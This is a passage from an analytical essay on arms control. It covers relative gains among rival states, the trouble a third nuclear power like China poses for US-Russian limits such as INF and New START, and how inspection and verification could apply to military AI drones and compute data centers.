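Domestic politics further complicates cooperation. Milner, in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, observed that research on cooperation had tended to focus on the international system, and the games above likewise treat each state as a single decision-maker. Oye notes that arms suppliers and defense planners often resist cancelling a weapon, even in response to a rival's action. Each additional party brings more domestic opponents, any of whom may block their own country's compliance.

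### Two rivals watch each other more closely

An agreement between two states avoids many of these problems, but the rivalry between them may be more intense. Waltz thought the typical danger in a bipolar world was overreaction. Each superpower knows who its main rival is, tends to treat that rival's gains as its own losses, and responds even when little is at stake. He considered miscalculation the greater danger in a multipolar world. Waltz (2000) connects this to uncertainty about states' relative strength, which makes multipolar competition more complicated.

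Waltz preferred the danger of overreaction in a bipolar world to that of miscalculation in a multipolar one, because overreaction mostly wastes money and causes small wars, while miscalculation can lead to a great-power war. That ranking is sensible if the goal is to prevent a world war, but it is less comforting for arms control, which exists partly to prevent the wasteful buildups that Waltz was willing to tolerate.

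In *Civil Wars & the Structure of World Power*, Barry Posen similarly describes each Cold War superpower as "obsessed with the threat posed by the other". Kupchan adds that superpowers in a bipolar system balance each other mainly by internal means such as arms buildups. One likely reason is that no available ally is strong enough to change the balance.

Two rivals can have reasons to keep arming even if neither expects a war. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states whose weapons help them deter attack or take territory and also affect how they resolve other disputes. A government might therefore resist a limit on its weapons because the limit would weaken its bargaining power over trade or a disputed border.

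Deutsch and Singer argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964) that more powers would make the system more stable because a government has limited attention to give to foreign rivals. If it divides that attention evenly, a state with one rival gives it everything, while a state with nine gives each about 11 percent. If a serious conflict requires some minimum share of attention, a state with many rivals is less likely to give any one of them that much.

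They also argue that multipolar systems are more likely to produce crosscutting alliances, an idea Haas (1970) calls the "interaction opportunity" hypothesis. A state's opponent on one issue may then be its partner on another, which gives both states a reason to limit their dispute.

In Deutsch and Singer's model, even a multipolar balance of power eventually destroys itself, although a tight bipolar system is much less stable. They hoped that a gradual move to multipolarity would give governments time to find a better basis for world order, provided they could slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Their definition of stability included the survival of most states and the absence of large wars, but not lower levels of arms.

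Divided attention may slow the race between any two states without reducing the total number of weapons. Suppose one of ten states buys 90 drones. If each of its nine rivals expects to face a ninth of them, each buys ten in response, and together they buy 90, as many as a single rival would buy in a two-state world. If each rival fears facing all 90 drones, each buys 90, and together they buy 810.

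Zagare's results depend on the same assumption. If a state has to divide its weapons among many rivals, each rival has less to fear from its arming and less to gain from its restraint. This calms the rivalry between each pair of states but strengthens the temptation to free-ride. If a weapon threatens every rival at full strength, adding parties has neither effect. Advocates of multipolarity who argue that divided attention calms rivalry must therefore accept that it also encourages free-riding.

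Samuel Huntington would have rejected the comparison, because he thought every apparent race among three or more states was really a set of two-sided races. Zagare replies that naval competition among Britain, the United States and Japan before 1922 involved all three. Each probably planned its fleet with both rivals in mind.

Research on war doesn't settle how polarity affects restraint in arming. A system can avoid major war and still have a costly arms race, as the Cold War showed. The Stimson Center finds that multipolar periods have more wars, but the additional ones are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than great-power wars. Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* uses a simple game to show that systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable, even when one state's gain is always another's loss. According to *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity,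 and International Stability*, arms-control theorists generally think nuclear deterrence is more stable between two powers than among several, while traditional balance-of-power theory favors having more than two powers.

### Gains compared with a rival's gains

More specifically, two rivals may fail to agree because they worry about relative gains. A state may accept a small benefit if its partner gains the same amount, but reject a larger one if the partner gains even more and could later use the advantage against it.

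Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states. It can turn an otherwise manageable situation into something like a prisoner's dilemma. But it matters less when there are more than two competitors. It also matters much less if the states did not face a prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

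A simplified case shows why numbers could have this effect. Two states in a group of n make a deal, and the others gain nothing from it. One state gains a and its partner gains b. The first state compares its own gain with the average gain of all the others, b/(n − 1), and gives that comparison a weight w between 0 and 1. The deal is worth this much to it:

a − wb/(n − 1)

Suppose that a is 2 and b is 4. With two states, the deal is worth 2 − 4w to the first state, which accepts it only if w is at most 0.5. With three states, the deal is worth 2 − 2w, so the first state accepts it at any weight up to the maximum of 1, where the state breaks even. With ten states, the deal is worth more than 1.5 even at the maximum weight.

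When w is 1 and there are only two states, each cares only about its lead over the other. They can't both move ahead, so no deal can make both better off. When there are more states, two partners can both gain on the outsiders. Relative gains may then give the partners a reason to cooperate and the outsiders a reason to join or obstruct the deal.

This case agrees with Snidal's finding about the effect of numbers, but it is much simpler than his model, and its thresholds are only illustrative. The basic arrangement is the same. *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, CORDIS's summary of an EU research project, describes Snidal's model as two states cooperating while others remain outside.

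### The objections to Snidal

*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) is a debate about how far this result goes. Grieco, who had introduced relative gains into the prisoner's dilemma, objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. He found a separate model by Powell more constructive, but thought it left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Powell defended trying different assumptions about what states want and what constrains them. Snidal gave another proof that concern about relative gains matters less as the number of states grows, and argued that this did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed.

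The simplified case depends heavily on the assumption that a state gives equal weight to every other state. If it instead gives 90 percent of the weight to its partner in the deal and spreads the rest over all the others, the deal is worth 2 − 3.6w, and the state accepts it only if w is at most about 0.56. That is close to the two-state threshold even with 190 other states, so a large number of states does little to make the deal acceptable when one rival gets nearly all the weight.

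Snidal accepts that relative gains can still influence which states cooperate if only a few dominate world politics. His result is therefore a good reason not to assume that relative gains block cooperation everywhere, but it is less reassuring about the two strongest states, each of which sees the other as its main competitor.

Mosher (2003) challenges the result on different grounds in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*. Mosher argues that states compare percentage gains, not absolute ones, and that the number of states usually rises because an existing state breaks up. Under these assumptions, relative gains can still inhibit cooperation in many conditions.

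Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two states each have a strength of 100, and a deal adds 2 percent to the first and 4 percent to the second. If the second state splits into two halves and both remain in the deal, each half has a strength of 50 and gains 2, which is still 4 percent. The average gain of its rivals has not changed, so the first state is as reluctant as before. If only one half remains in the deal, the other gains nothing, so the average falls to 2 percent and the first state finds the deal easier to accept.

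The effect of a new pole may therefore depend on how it emerges. An independent power that rises outside the rivalry can draw attention away from it. The breakup of one rival may change little if the other still faces the same total strength.

The CORDIS summary also objects that Snidal's conclusions are wrong for public goods, which benefit states whether or not they contribute. Zagare's game shows how this can happen. In a two-state coalition, each member scores 1/3 and the outsider scores 4/3, so a member compares its 1/3 with an average of 5/6 for the other two states. If it gives that comparison a weight of w and its own score a weight of 1 − w, the coalition is worth 1/3 − 5w/6, which is above zero only if w is less than 0.4. If all three states hold back, each scores 1 and the agreement is worth 1 − w, so every state accepts it unless it cares only about relative gains.

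A third state therefore makes an agreement easier to accept if only the parties benefit, but can make it harder to accept if the third state also benefits without limiting itself. For two rivals considering limits on a weapon, it matters whether a third state would fall behind them or catch up while they held back.

### When free-riding or rivalry is the greater obstacle

Free-riding should be the greater obstacle when many states can make a weapon, when outsiders benefit from others' restraint, and when no small group receives much of the benefit. Cheap drones nearly meet these conditions. If two states promised to give up some kind of autonomous drone, dozens of others could still build it, and the two might worry more about those outsiders than about each other. A multilateral agreement would have to offer large benefits, require little sacrifice or include penalties for individual violators.

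Rivalry should be the greater obstacle when two states are far ahead, each plans mainly around the other, and a small advantage now could become a lasting lead. Frontier AI fits these conditions better than any other part of military AI. Inviting many more governments to the talks would not make Washington and Beijing less concerned about each other. Designing an agreement from which both gain about equally would help more. In the simplified case, two states with equal gains accept a deal as long as the weight they put on relative gains is below 1.

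Agreeing on equal terms can still take a long time. Fearon pointed out in a 1998 article that governments must choose among many possible agreements before they can enforce one. If they expect the agreement to last, the threat of future retaliation makes compliance more likely, but each side also has more reason to hold out for better terms. Fearon thinks this may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory of cooperation does. With two parties, the main difficulty may therefore be settling the terms, while a larger group is more likely to have trouble enforcing them.

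Under unbalanced multipolarity, the two leaders may watch each other as closely as they would in a bipolar world, while many weaker states continue to arm. The leaders can still reach a useful agreement if they receive a large enough share of its benefits, or if outsiders cannot exploit their restraint. They will have much less reason to agree if a third state can use the weapon they would limit to catch up with them.

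Some forms of restraint benefit a state whatever other states do. A government that keeps software from launching its nuclear weapons, for example, protects itself from its own errors. If that benefit alone outweighs the drawbacks, the government should hold back even without an agreement. Other states would still gain from knowing that it had done so.

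## What a third power does to a limit between two

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of what happens to a limit between two rivals when a third power grows. According to Perkovich's *No Losers*, only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States and Russia (formerly the Soviet Union), have ever negotiated limits or cuts. Their treaties began with SALT I in 1972, and the last expired in February 2026. China was never a party to any of them, but its missiles and warheads helped to undo two.

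### Why parity works for two and fails for three

Two rivals can both insist on having at least as many weapons as the other. Any equal number satisfies them, whether it is 10 or 10,000. Suppose instead that there are three states with a, b and c weapons, and that each wants at least as many as the other two combined:

a ≥ b + c

b ≥ a + c

c ≥ a + b

Adding the three lines gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c), which is possible only if the total is zero. Even two states can't each match the other two combined unless the third state has nothing, because adding the first two lines gives 0 ≥ 2c.

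Each state could instead demand only some fraction k of the other two states' combined total. The same addition shows that all three can have this only if k is at most one-half, which is what equal ceilings give them. With a ceiling of 1,550 warheads each, any one state would face 3,100 if the other two aligned.

In practice, the three do not all plan against one another. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who ran the Russian defense ministry's treaty department, says in an interview with Averre (2026), in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, that Russia deters the United States, Britain and France; the United States deters Russia and China; and China deters the United States and India. But the problem remains, because if Washington wants to match Russia and China together while Moscow wants to match Washington, no pair of US and Russian warhead totals satisfies both as long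 as China has any warheads.

To match Russia's roughly 4,400 warheads and China's 620 combined, the United States would need about 5,020. If Russia then sought parity at 5,020, the American requirement would rise to 5,640. Each round would add another 620, even if China built nothing more and stayed out of negotiations. No government follows this rule exactly, but the Pentagon's 2026 strategy warns of a "simultaneity problem", meaning that adversaries could act together in several regions.

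The arithmetic matters only to governments that measure security by ratios. For simple deterrence, a state needs enough warheads to retaliate after an attack. If it has 400 on submarines that no rival can find, those 400 survive whether the attackers have 1,550 warheads or 3,100. China relied for decades on an arsenal far smaller than its rivals'. Donald Trump said in November 2026 that "you only need about ten". But a state that also wants to destroy enemy missiles before launch needs more warheads whenever a rival digs more silos. A third power's silos give it more targets to cover.

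### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States withdrew on August 2, 2019, citing Russian violations. Perkovich agrees that Russia had cheated by deploying a prohibited missile.

Zagare nonetheless considers China the main strategic reason the United States left the treaty. China was free to build the missiles that the other two had given up, and it did. The treaty kept the United States from basing similar missiles in Asia to offset them. As evidence, Zagare cites the Trump administration's call for a three-way treaty soon after it announced that it would leave this one.

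That timing is suggestive, but the violation was a sufficient reason by itself, since a ban that one side breaks does little for the other. The two explanations are also compatible. The United States might have accepted some disadvantage in Asia in return for a ban that still protected it from Russian missiles. Once Russia cheated, the United States still had the disadvantage in Asia but no longer got the full benefit in Europe.

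Perkovich adds that when the military balance shifts after a treaty is signed, the disadvantaged party becomes interested in cheating or leaving, and that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way too. A limit between two powers can therefore lose its value for both as a third arms.

The limit ended in Europe as well as in Asia. Russia has since used the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile, against Ukraine with conventional warheads and has started building a base for it in Belarus, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). A ban that applied only in Europe would have left Washington free to respond to China, but it would have been fragile because armies can move such missiles between regions.

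### New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. The pandemic interrupted the inspections, and in February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He still promised to respect the warhead limits, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*.

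In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to the limits for one more year after the treaty ended, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found no sign that he answered before the deadline. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, said that a treaty "with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate", as RFE/RL reported.

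Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, names the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up as key obstacles to extending the treaty. The war ended cooperation on inspections three years before the treaty expired, and China had no part in that. China's build-up made Washington doubt that 1,550 deployed warheads were still enough, an objection to the limit itself that would have remained even if relations with Moscow had been good.

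### How large the third arsenal is

In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate the Russian and Chinese stockpiles for January 2026. The American figure below follows from their estimate that the United States and Russia together hold 83 percent of the world's 9,745 usable warheads. The figures for deployed American and Russian warheads are from The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, which reports SIPRI's data.

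| | Usable warheads | Deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | over 1,700 |
| United States | about 3,700 | over 1,700 |
| China | about 620 | up to 34 |

All of these figures are uncertain, and the end of New START has removed the declarations that made the American and Russian ones easier to check. US Strategic Command estimates that Russia has 4,600 warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600. The deployed totals are above New START's limit of 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so they don't show that either country broke the limit.

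China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, but by these estimates it added only about 20 warheads in 2025. To reach 1,000 by the start of 2030, it would have to add about 95 a year. SIPRI notes that even then it would have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States. China's launchers are a better reason for American concern. It already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either country, and it has loaded hundreds of missiles into new silos, so it could deploy many more warheads if it built them.

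### Three-way talks and China's refusal

The United States has sought a three-way agreement with Russia and China since Trump's first term. It also wanted to limit all Russian warheads, including the shorter-range ones that New START left out. CISAC's *What comes after New START?* notes that it achieved neither aim. The White House repeated the call after Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026).

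China's main objection to three-way limits is that the other two arsenals dwarf its own. While that remains so, it calls such limits "not fair, reasonable, or realistic." Péczeli, in *Strategic Stability and the Future of Arms Control*, gives further reasons. Beijing holds that strategic stability talks only make sense between nuclear equals, suspects that Washington wants to lock in Chinese weaknesses, and thinks openness about forces helps the stronger side find targets. It also wants the United States to acknowledge that each country can destroy the other, which Washington has declined to do.

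The objection has some force because the American and Chinese arsenals differ so much in size. A freeze at today's levels would hold China to about one-sixth of the American stockpile. A common ceiling of 1,550 on all usable warheads would let China more than double its arsenal while the United States cut its own by more than half. It would be hard to persuade China to accept the freeze or the United States to accept the common ceiling.

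Russia's own condition is that Britain and France join as well. Buzhinsky would add India and Pakistan. Each new member brings its own rivals, so the list soon includes most of the nuclear states. Russia also has little to gain from China's membership, since it does not aim its deterrent at Beijing. Péczeli warns that Russia and China could work together in three-way talks to extract a one-sided deal from Washington.

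In Shenzhen, the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but agreed on no limits or timetable. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates, which may be a change in position. But Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 warheads. That would leave the United States with about 1,700, still nearly three times China's total.

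Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, suggested before the summit that a loose framework without numbers would be a useful start, because China had been so unwilling to discuss controls at all. The Shenzhen promise is close to that. Коммерсантъ's *Рябков* (2026) reports that a day later the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either between Russia and the United States alone or with China included.

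### Unequal ceilings

Péczeli lists three ways past agreements have handled unequal forces. The parties can accept the same limit even if one must cut more to reach it, accept different limits on the same weapon, or accept limits on different weapons.

The Washington naval conference of 1921–22 used the second and third together. The United States and Britain soon agreed on a plan to hold the American, British and Japanese battle fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan wanted 10:10:7, but accepted 5:5:3 after the other two let it keep a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, and promised not to fortify their bases in parts of the Pacific. If the United States and Britain had aligned against it, Japan would have had 3 ships to their 10, compared with 5 to their 10 under equal ceilings. The promise about bases made this easier to accept, because an enemy fleet is less dangerous without a nearby base.

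The same three powers failed to limit smaller warships in 1927 because the United States and Britain could not agree on what equality between their cruisers meant. The three succeeded in 1930, after the United States and Britain had settled that question. In both successes, the two leading navies agreed on terms before winning over the third. The United States and Russia have no such terms to offer China now.

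A modern bargain might trade warheads for missile defenses. Moscow and Beijing have jointly condemned Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, and Gottemoeller expects both to raise it in any negotiation. Perkovich suggests offering China talks on trade-offs between interceptors and offensive missiles with ranges above 500 kilometers. Such trades are hard to negotiate because there is no agreed way to compare the value of an interceptor with that of a warhead.

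### Whether the third power is a pretext

Some critics think Washington uses China as an excuse. Zagare reports that some saw the first call for a three-way treaty as an attempt to undercut New START. Perkovich argues that recent American administrations have invited China to talks on terms they knew it would reject, because the offer helped win money from Congress for new weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* found no indication that Trump's team had proposed arms control or risk reduction talks to China since January 2025. The association wanted the United States and Russia to keep their limits while Washington opened separate two-way talks with Beijing.

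The numbers of deployed warheads support the critics. If the United States and Russia had both stayed at 1,550 deployed warheads, China's would have raised the total facing the United States by about 2 percent. The United States also has up to 2,000 usable warheads that it has not deployed, about three times China's whole stockpile. It could have accepted another year of limits at little risk, although Russia's offer came without inspections.

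Even so, the problem is real, even if a government exploits it. American planners have to consider what China could deploy in the 2030s, because a new treaty would probably still be in force then. An escape clause is meant for this situation. New START let either party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. A more precise clause in the 1930 naval treaty let a member exceed its limits if an outside power's shipbuilding threatened its security. A new treaty could name a trigger, such as 500 deployed Chinese warheads.

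This would preserve the limit only while China stayed below the trigger, which might be years. After that, if the United States added 500 warheads to answer China, Russia would face 500 more American warheads and would want to add its own. The clause would also let China decide how long the treaty lasted. These weaknesses are reasons to expect a two-party limit to end eventually, but having no limit in the meantime is no better protection against China.

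Offers made for show can also lead to treaties. In 1981, Richard Perle, a Pentagon official known for his hostility to arms control, persuaded Ronald Reagan to propose banning intermediate-range missiles entirely. Perkovich presents the proposal as a way to keep Congress paying for new weapons. Six years later Mikhail Gorbachev accepted it, and it became the INF Treaty.

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, proposes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that all five recognised nuclear powers freeze their forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START. This would meet Russia's condition about Britain and France, but it would leave China's objection unresolved because it would fix the present ratios between their forces while it lasted.

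### What carries over to AI

Military AI has no countable unit like a warhead, and the same model may plan both supply routes and strikes. Péczeli concludes that agreements on such technologies should limit particular applications and behavior. Perkovich takes a similar view of cyber weapons, arguing that states can at most agree to leave certain targets alone and keep malicious code from spreading.

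The parity arithmetic matters much less for rules of this kind. If three states promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, none of them ends up outnumbered two to one, because the promise doesn't set a number of weapons. A third state's faster missiles could still weaken the promise, whether or not that state had signed it, because they would leave other governments less time to decide and so tempt them to automate.

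Russia matters as much to a limit on AI in nuclear command as to a limit on warheads. The United States and China hold about 44 percent of the world's usable nuclear warheads, and adding Russia raises the share to about 89 percent. Washington and Beijing's statement on nuclear decisions therefore leaves out the country with the largest arsenal. Russia should have to give up little by joining for now, since Kristensen and Korda report that AI in nuclear command is assumed to do mainly support work, such as predicting maintenance needs. Perry World House thinks agreements that cover both AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than agreements on other issues in either field. It adds that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for a deal made now to stay relevant for years.

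Computing capacity is the closest thing in AI to a warhead count. Russia hardly matters to a limit on it, because almost all the largest models are American or Chinese. But the United States leads China by about seven to one in capacity, close to its six-to-one lead in warheads. A freeze would lock in China's disadvantage, while a common ceiling might restrict only the United States for years. China could therefore raise the same objection it has to nuclear limits, even with no third power involved.

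An escape clause would suit such a limit better than it suits limits on nuclear weapons, because every outsider is still far behind. The two leading states could keep the limit until a third state's largest data centers approached it. They would also have to watch for outsiders renting computing capacity abroad or building on downloaded models, both of which are harder to detect than a missile silo.

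Russia could still upset a bargain on frontier AI without being part of it. If it feared that American AI could find its submarines and mobile missiles, it might respond with more warheads, since it has no comparable AI. Washington would compare those warheads with its own. Ryabkov said in November that it would be rash to treat stability as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapon are appearing. Russia might therefore ask for limits on other countries' AI in return for limits on its warheads, a trade between different weapons of the kind Péczeli describes.

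The INF Treaty is the closest precedent for a limit on drones that choose their own targets, since outsiders already have them. An escape clause would be of little use, because either party could invoke it on the first day.

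## What inspection reveals, and to how many

A limit on weapons does little unless each party can tell whether the others are keeping it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom remove this doubt by letting inspectors in, because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn enough to help plan an attack. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

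### How the model works

In the model, two states are in a dispute that lasts many rounds, and state A wants to prevent state B from arming. In each round, A either offers B a share of what is at stake or ends the game by attacking or starting an arms race. B decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest in arms. Investing is costly and may fail. If it succeeds, A finds out and has to make better offers from then on. If it fails, A may still detect the attempt, and monitors make detection more likely.

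Without a deal, B arms to get better offers, and A either tolerates this or acts first. Both outcomes waste resources that the two could have divided.

A deal needs monitoring good enough that B expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. Sometimes A's own spies and satellites are enough for this, and B can stay closed. If they are not, B has to open up, but the monitoring must not help A so much that A would rather attack than keep the deal. B can also throw the inspectors out and arm openly, so the deal must give both sides enough to resist these temptations.

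When a weapon is more decisive, monitors must detect more while giving away less, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the whole dispute is worth 100, and a conflict now would leave A with 50 and B with 47. New arms would raise B's figure to 57. Each attempt to get them lowers B's payoff by 0.5 and succeeds one time in five. With a discount factor of 0.99, A must detect at least 37 percent of failed attempts, assuming monitoring reveals nothing else. Inspection must not raise what A would get from a conflict by more than 1.5. If the arms would instead raise B's figure to 62, A must detect 79 percent of failed attempts, and inspection must not raise A's figure by more than 0.5.

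If inspectors could learn nothing except whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting the weapon was. That result assumes B can't get far in arming before A reacts. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but searching them would also have revealed how his guards protected him. The office that had concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. He had reason to fear inspections, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide.

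Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The first claim is more convincing than the second, because Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended and Washington was trying to overthrow the Iraqi government anyway.

The trade-off also helps to explain why the naval conferences between the world wars limited battleships while similar talks on aircraft and armies failed. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could check compliance. But a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track of that. Allied inspectors had monitored German factories after 1918. Britain refused to allow inspectors on its own territory because what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard" would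 have been exposed, meaning how low its military stocks were.

Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded a few years later, after satellites had made it possible to count silos from above. But better sensors don't always help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that states can also use the information that verifies an agreement for other purposes. A picture that confirms the number of silos, for example, also shows an attacker where they are.

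The INF Treaty covered mobile missiles, which satellites could easily miss. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower visits and a sensor at a missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing its design. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that the sensor was necessary because the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside. Their warheads, however, gave off different patterns of neutrons.

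Uppsala University (2026) also concludes from this history that verification requires mutual trust when both sides feel very vulnerable. In Coe and Vaynman's model, good monitoring makes trust unnecessary. The INF case gives Coe and Vaynman some support. Soviet leaders accepted inspections after deciding that their own generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence, so the visits would do little military harm. But they decided this during a general thaw with Washington, and it is hard to tell how much the thaw and their view of the generals each contributed to their acceptance.

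The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries, but the trade-off may have caused only part of these races.

### Adding more inspectors

Coe and Vaynman's theory is about two states. Extending it to more is a fairly direct inference, because every party that inspects a site also learns from it. If ten states all inspect one another, each admits nine foreign teams, and there are 90 inspecting relationships, compared with two in the two-state case.

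The danger depends more on who the inspectors are than on how many there are. A hostile neighbor can do much more with the location of a missile base than a distant country with no long-range weapons can. India might accept American inspectors and refuse Pakistani ones. If every member has the same inspection rights, a state will show all of them only what it is willing to show the member it fears most. Friends can be a problem too. In the 1930s, Britain worried that France would learn how weak Britain was and stop relying on the British promise of protection.

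More parties can also make monitoring easier. They can pool what their satellites and spies find, and once a state's main rival has seen a site, showing it to others may do little additional harm.

An international agency could reduce the number of outsiders who see the details. Each of the ten states would admit only the agency's inspectors, who would tell the others only whether that state was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the trade-off. In practice, a state may fear that the agency is biased or that a rival has agents inside it, as happened with the inspectors in Iraq. A larger membership probably makes the fear of infiltration worse, because more governments have a reason and an opportunity to place an agent on the staff.

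### Reciprocal inspection and international agencies

American and Soviet inspectors reported directly to their own governments. The treaties therefore restricted where inspectors could go and what instruments they could bring. This arrangement also made enforcement simple, since either government could close its own sites if the other did. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, involved hundreds of inspections in its first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

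The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the agency's methods: accounts of declared material, visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared sites, tests samples and compares states' declarations with trade records. Any member that suspects another of cheating can request a surprise "challenge inspection". States have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities to the OPCW and have verifiably destroyed most of them.

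The agencies reach many more countries than reciprocal inspection did, but they are weaker when a state resists. The IAEA, for example, reports apparent violations mainly to the UN Security Council and leaves the response to states, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

The agencies have also had an easier task because much of what they inspect is civilian industry, or weapons plants that the owner is giving up and so has less reason to keep secret. States have been less willing to allow inspection of active military bases. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Inspectors under a treaty on military AI would often have to look inside weapons that armies intend to keep using.

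### Software that can change overnight

Few military capabilities are harder to inspect than autonomy. The same drone can fly with a human operator or choose its own target, and an army can install different software after the inspectors leave. This violates the assumption in Coe and Vaynman's model that cheating takes time.

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, but Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, find nothing comparable for AI. Researchers are trying to explain neural networks' behavior by examining their internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

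Showing the software to inspectors would create a severe trade-off, because a rival that knows how a drone recognises tanks can work out how to disguise its own. Since dozens of states have such drones, a general treaty might require each of them to show its software to many possible enemies, or to an agency they all trusted.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests attaching secure devices to the AI chips in some drones, which could verify how a drone makes decisions without revealing its code. The paper acknowledges that an army could stop the checks at any moment, but suggests the arrangement might still hold if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind. That is plausible for two rivals in peacetime, but in a war, an army whose drones were losing contact with their pilots would have a strong reason to switch the device off. The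 device would also not cover drones built with ordinary commercial chips.

### Data centers that can be counted

The largest AI models need buildings full of chips, and these buildings are far easier to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the problem into finding hidden chips, tracking new ones and making sure known ones are not used for forbidden work. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first.

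A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building its size. In one test of satellite images, a program found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones in the sample. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hospital's, and a hundred fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state trying to conceal its chips could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. That range includes the size of Horinger, one of China's largest sites.

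Whether an undetected site could break a limit on training runs depends on how high the limit is. The proposals reviewed would ban runs above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At about 40 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100 chips would pass the lowest threshold in three days but need about eight years to reach the highest. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could pass the lowest threshold in a month. A high limit is therefore much easier to check, but improvements in algorithms keep reducing the computing that a dangerous model requires.

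Other methods deal with sites that inspectors already know about. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six largely independent ways to check computing work that uses thousands of chips for months. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares ways to confirm where chips are. One method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the server's request, the chip must be within 300 kilometers of the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

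| Method | What it could detect | Stated limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Misses small or well-hidden sites | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips going to unmonitored sites | Does not locate chips already sold | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Timing a chip's replies | Chips that have left their declared location | Still novel | *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* |
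| Visits to data centers | Undeclared equipment at known sites | Labor-intensive and not continuous | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Security features in chips | Work that differs from what the owner declared | Unsolved technical problems, untrusted suppliers | Baker and colleagues |
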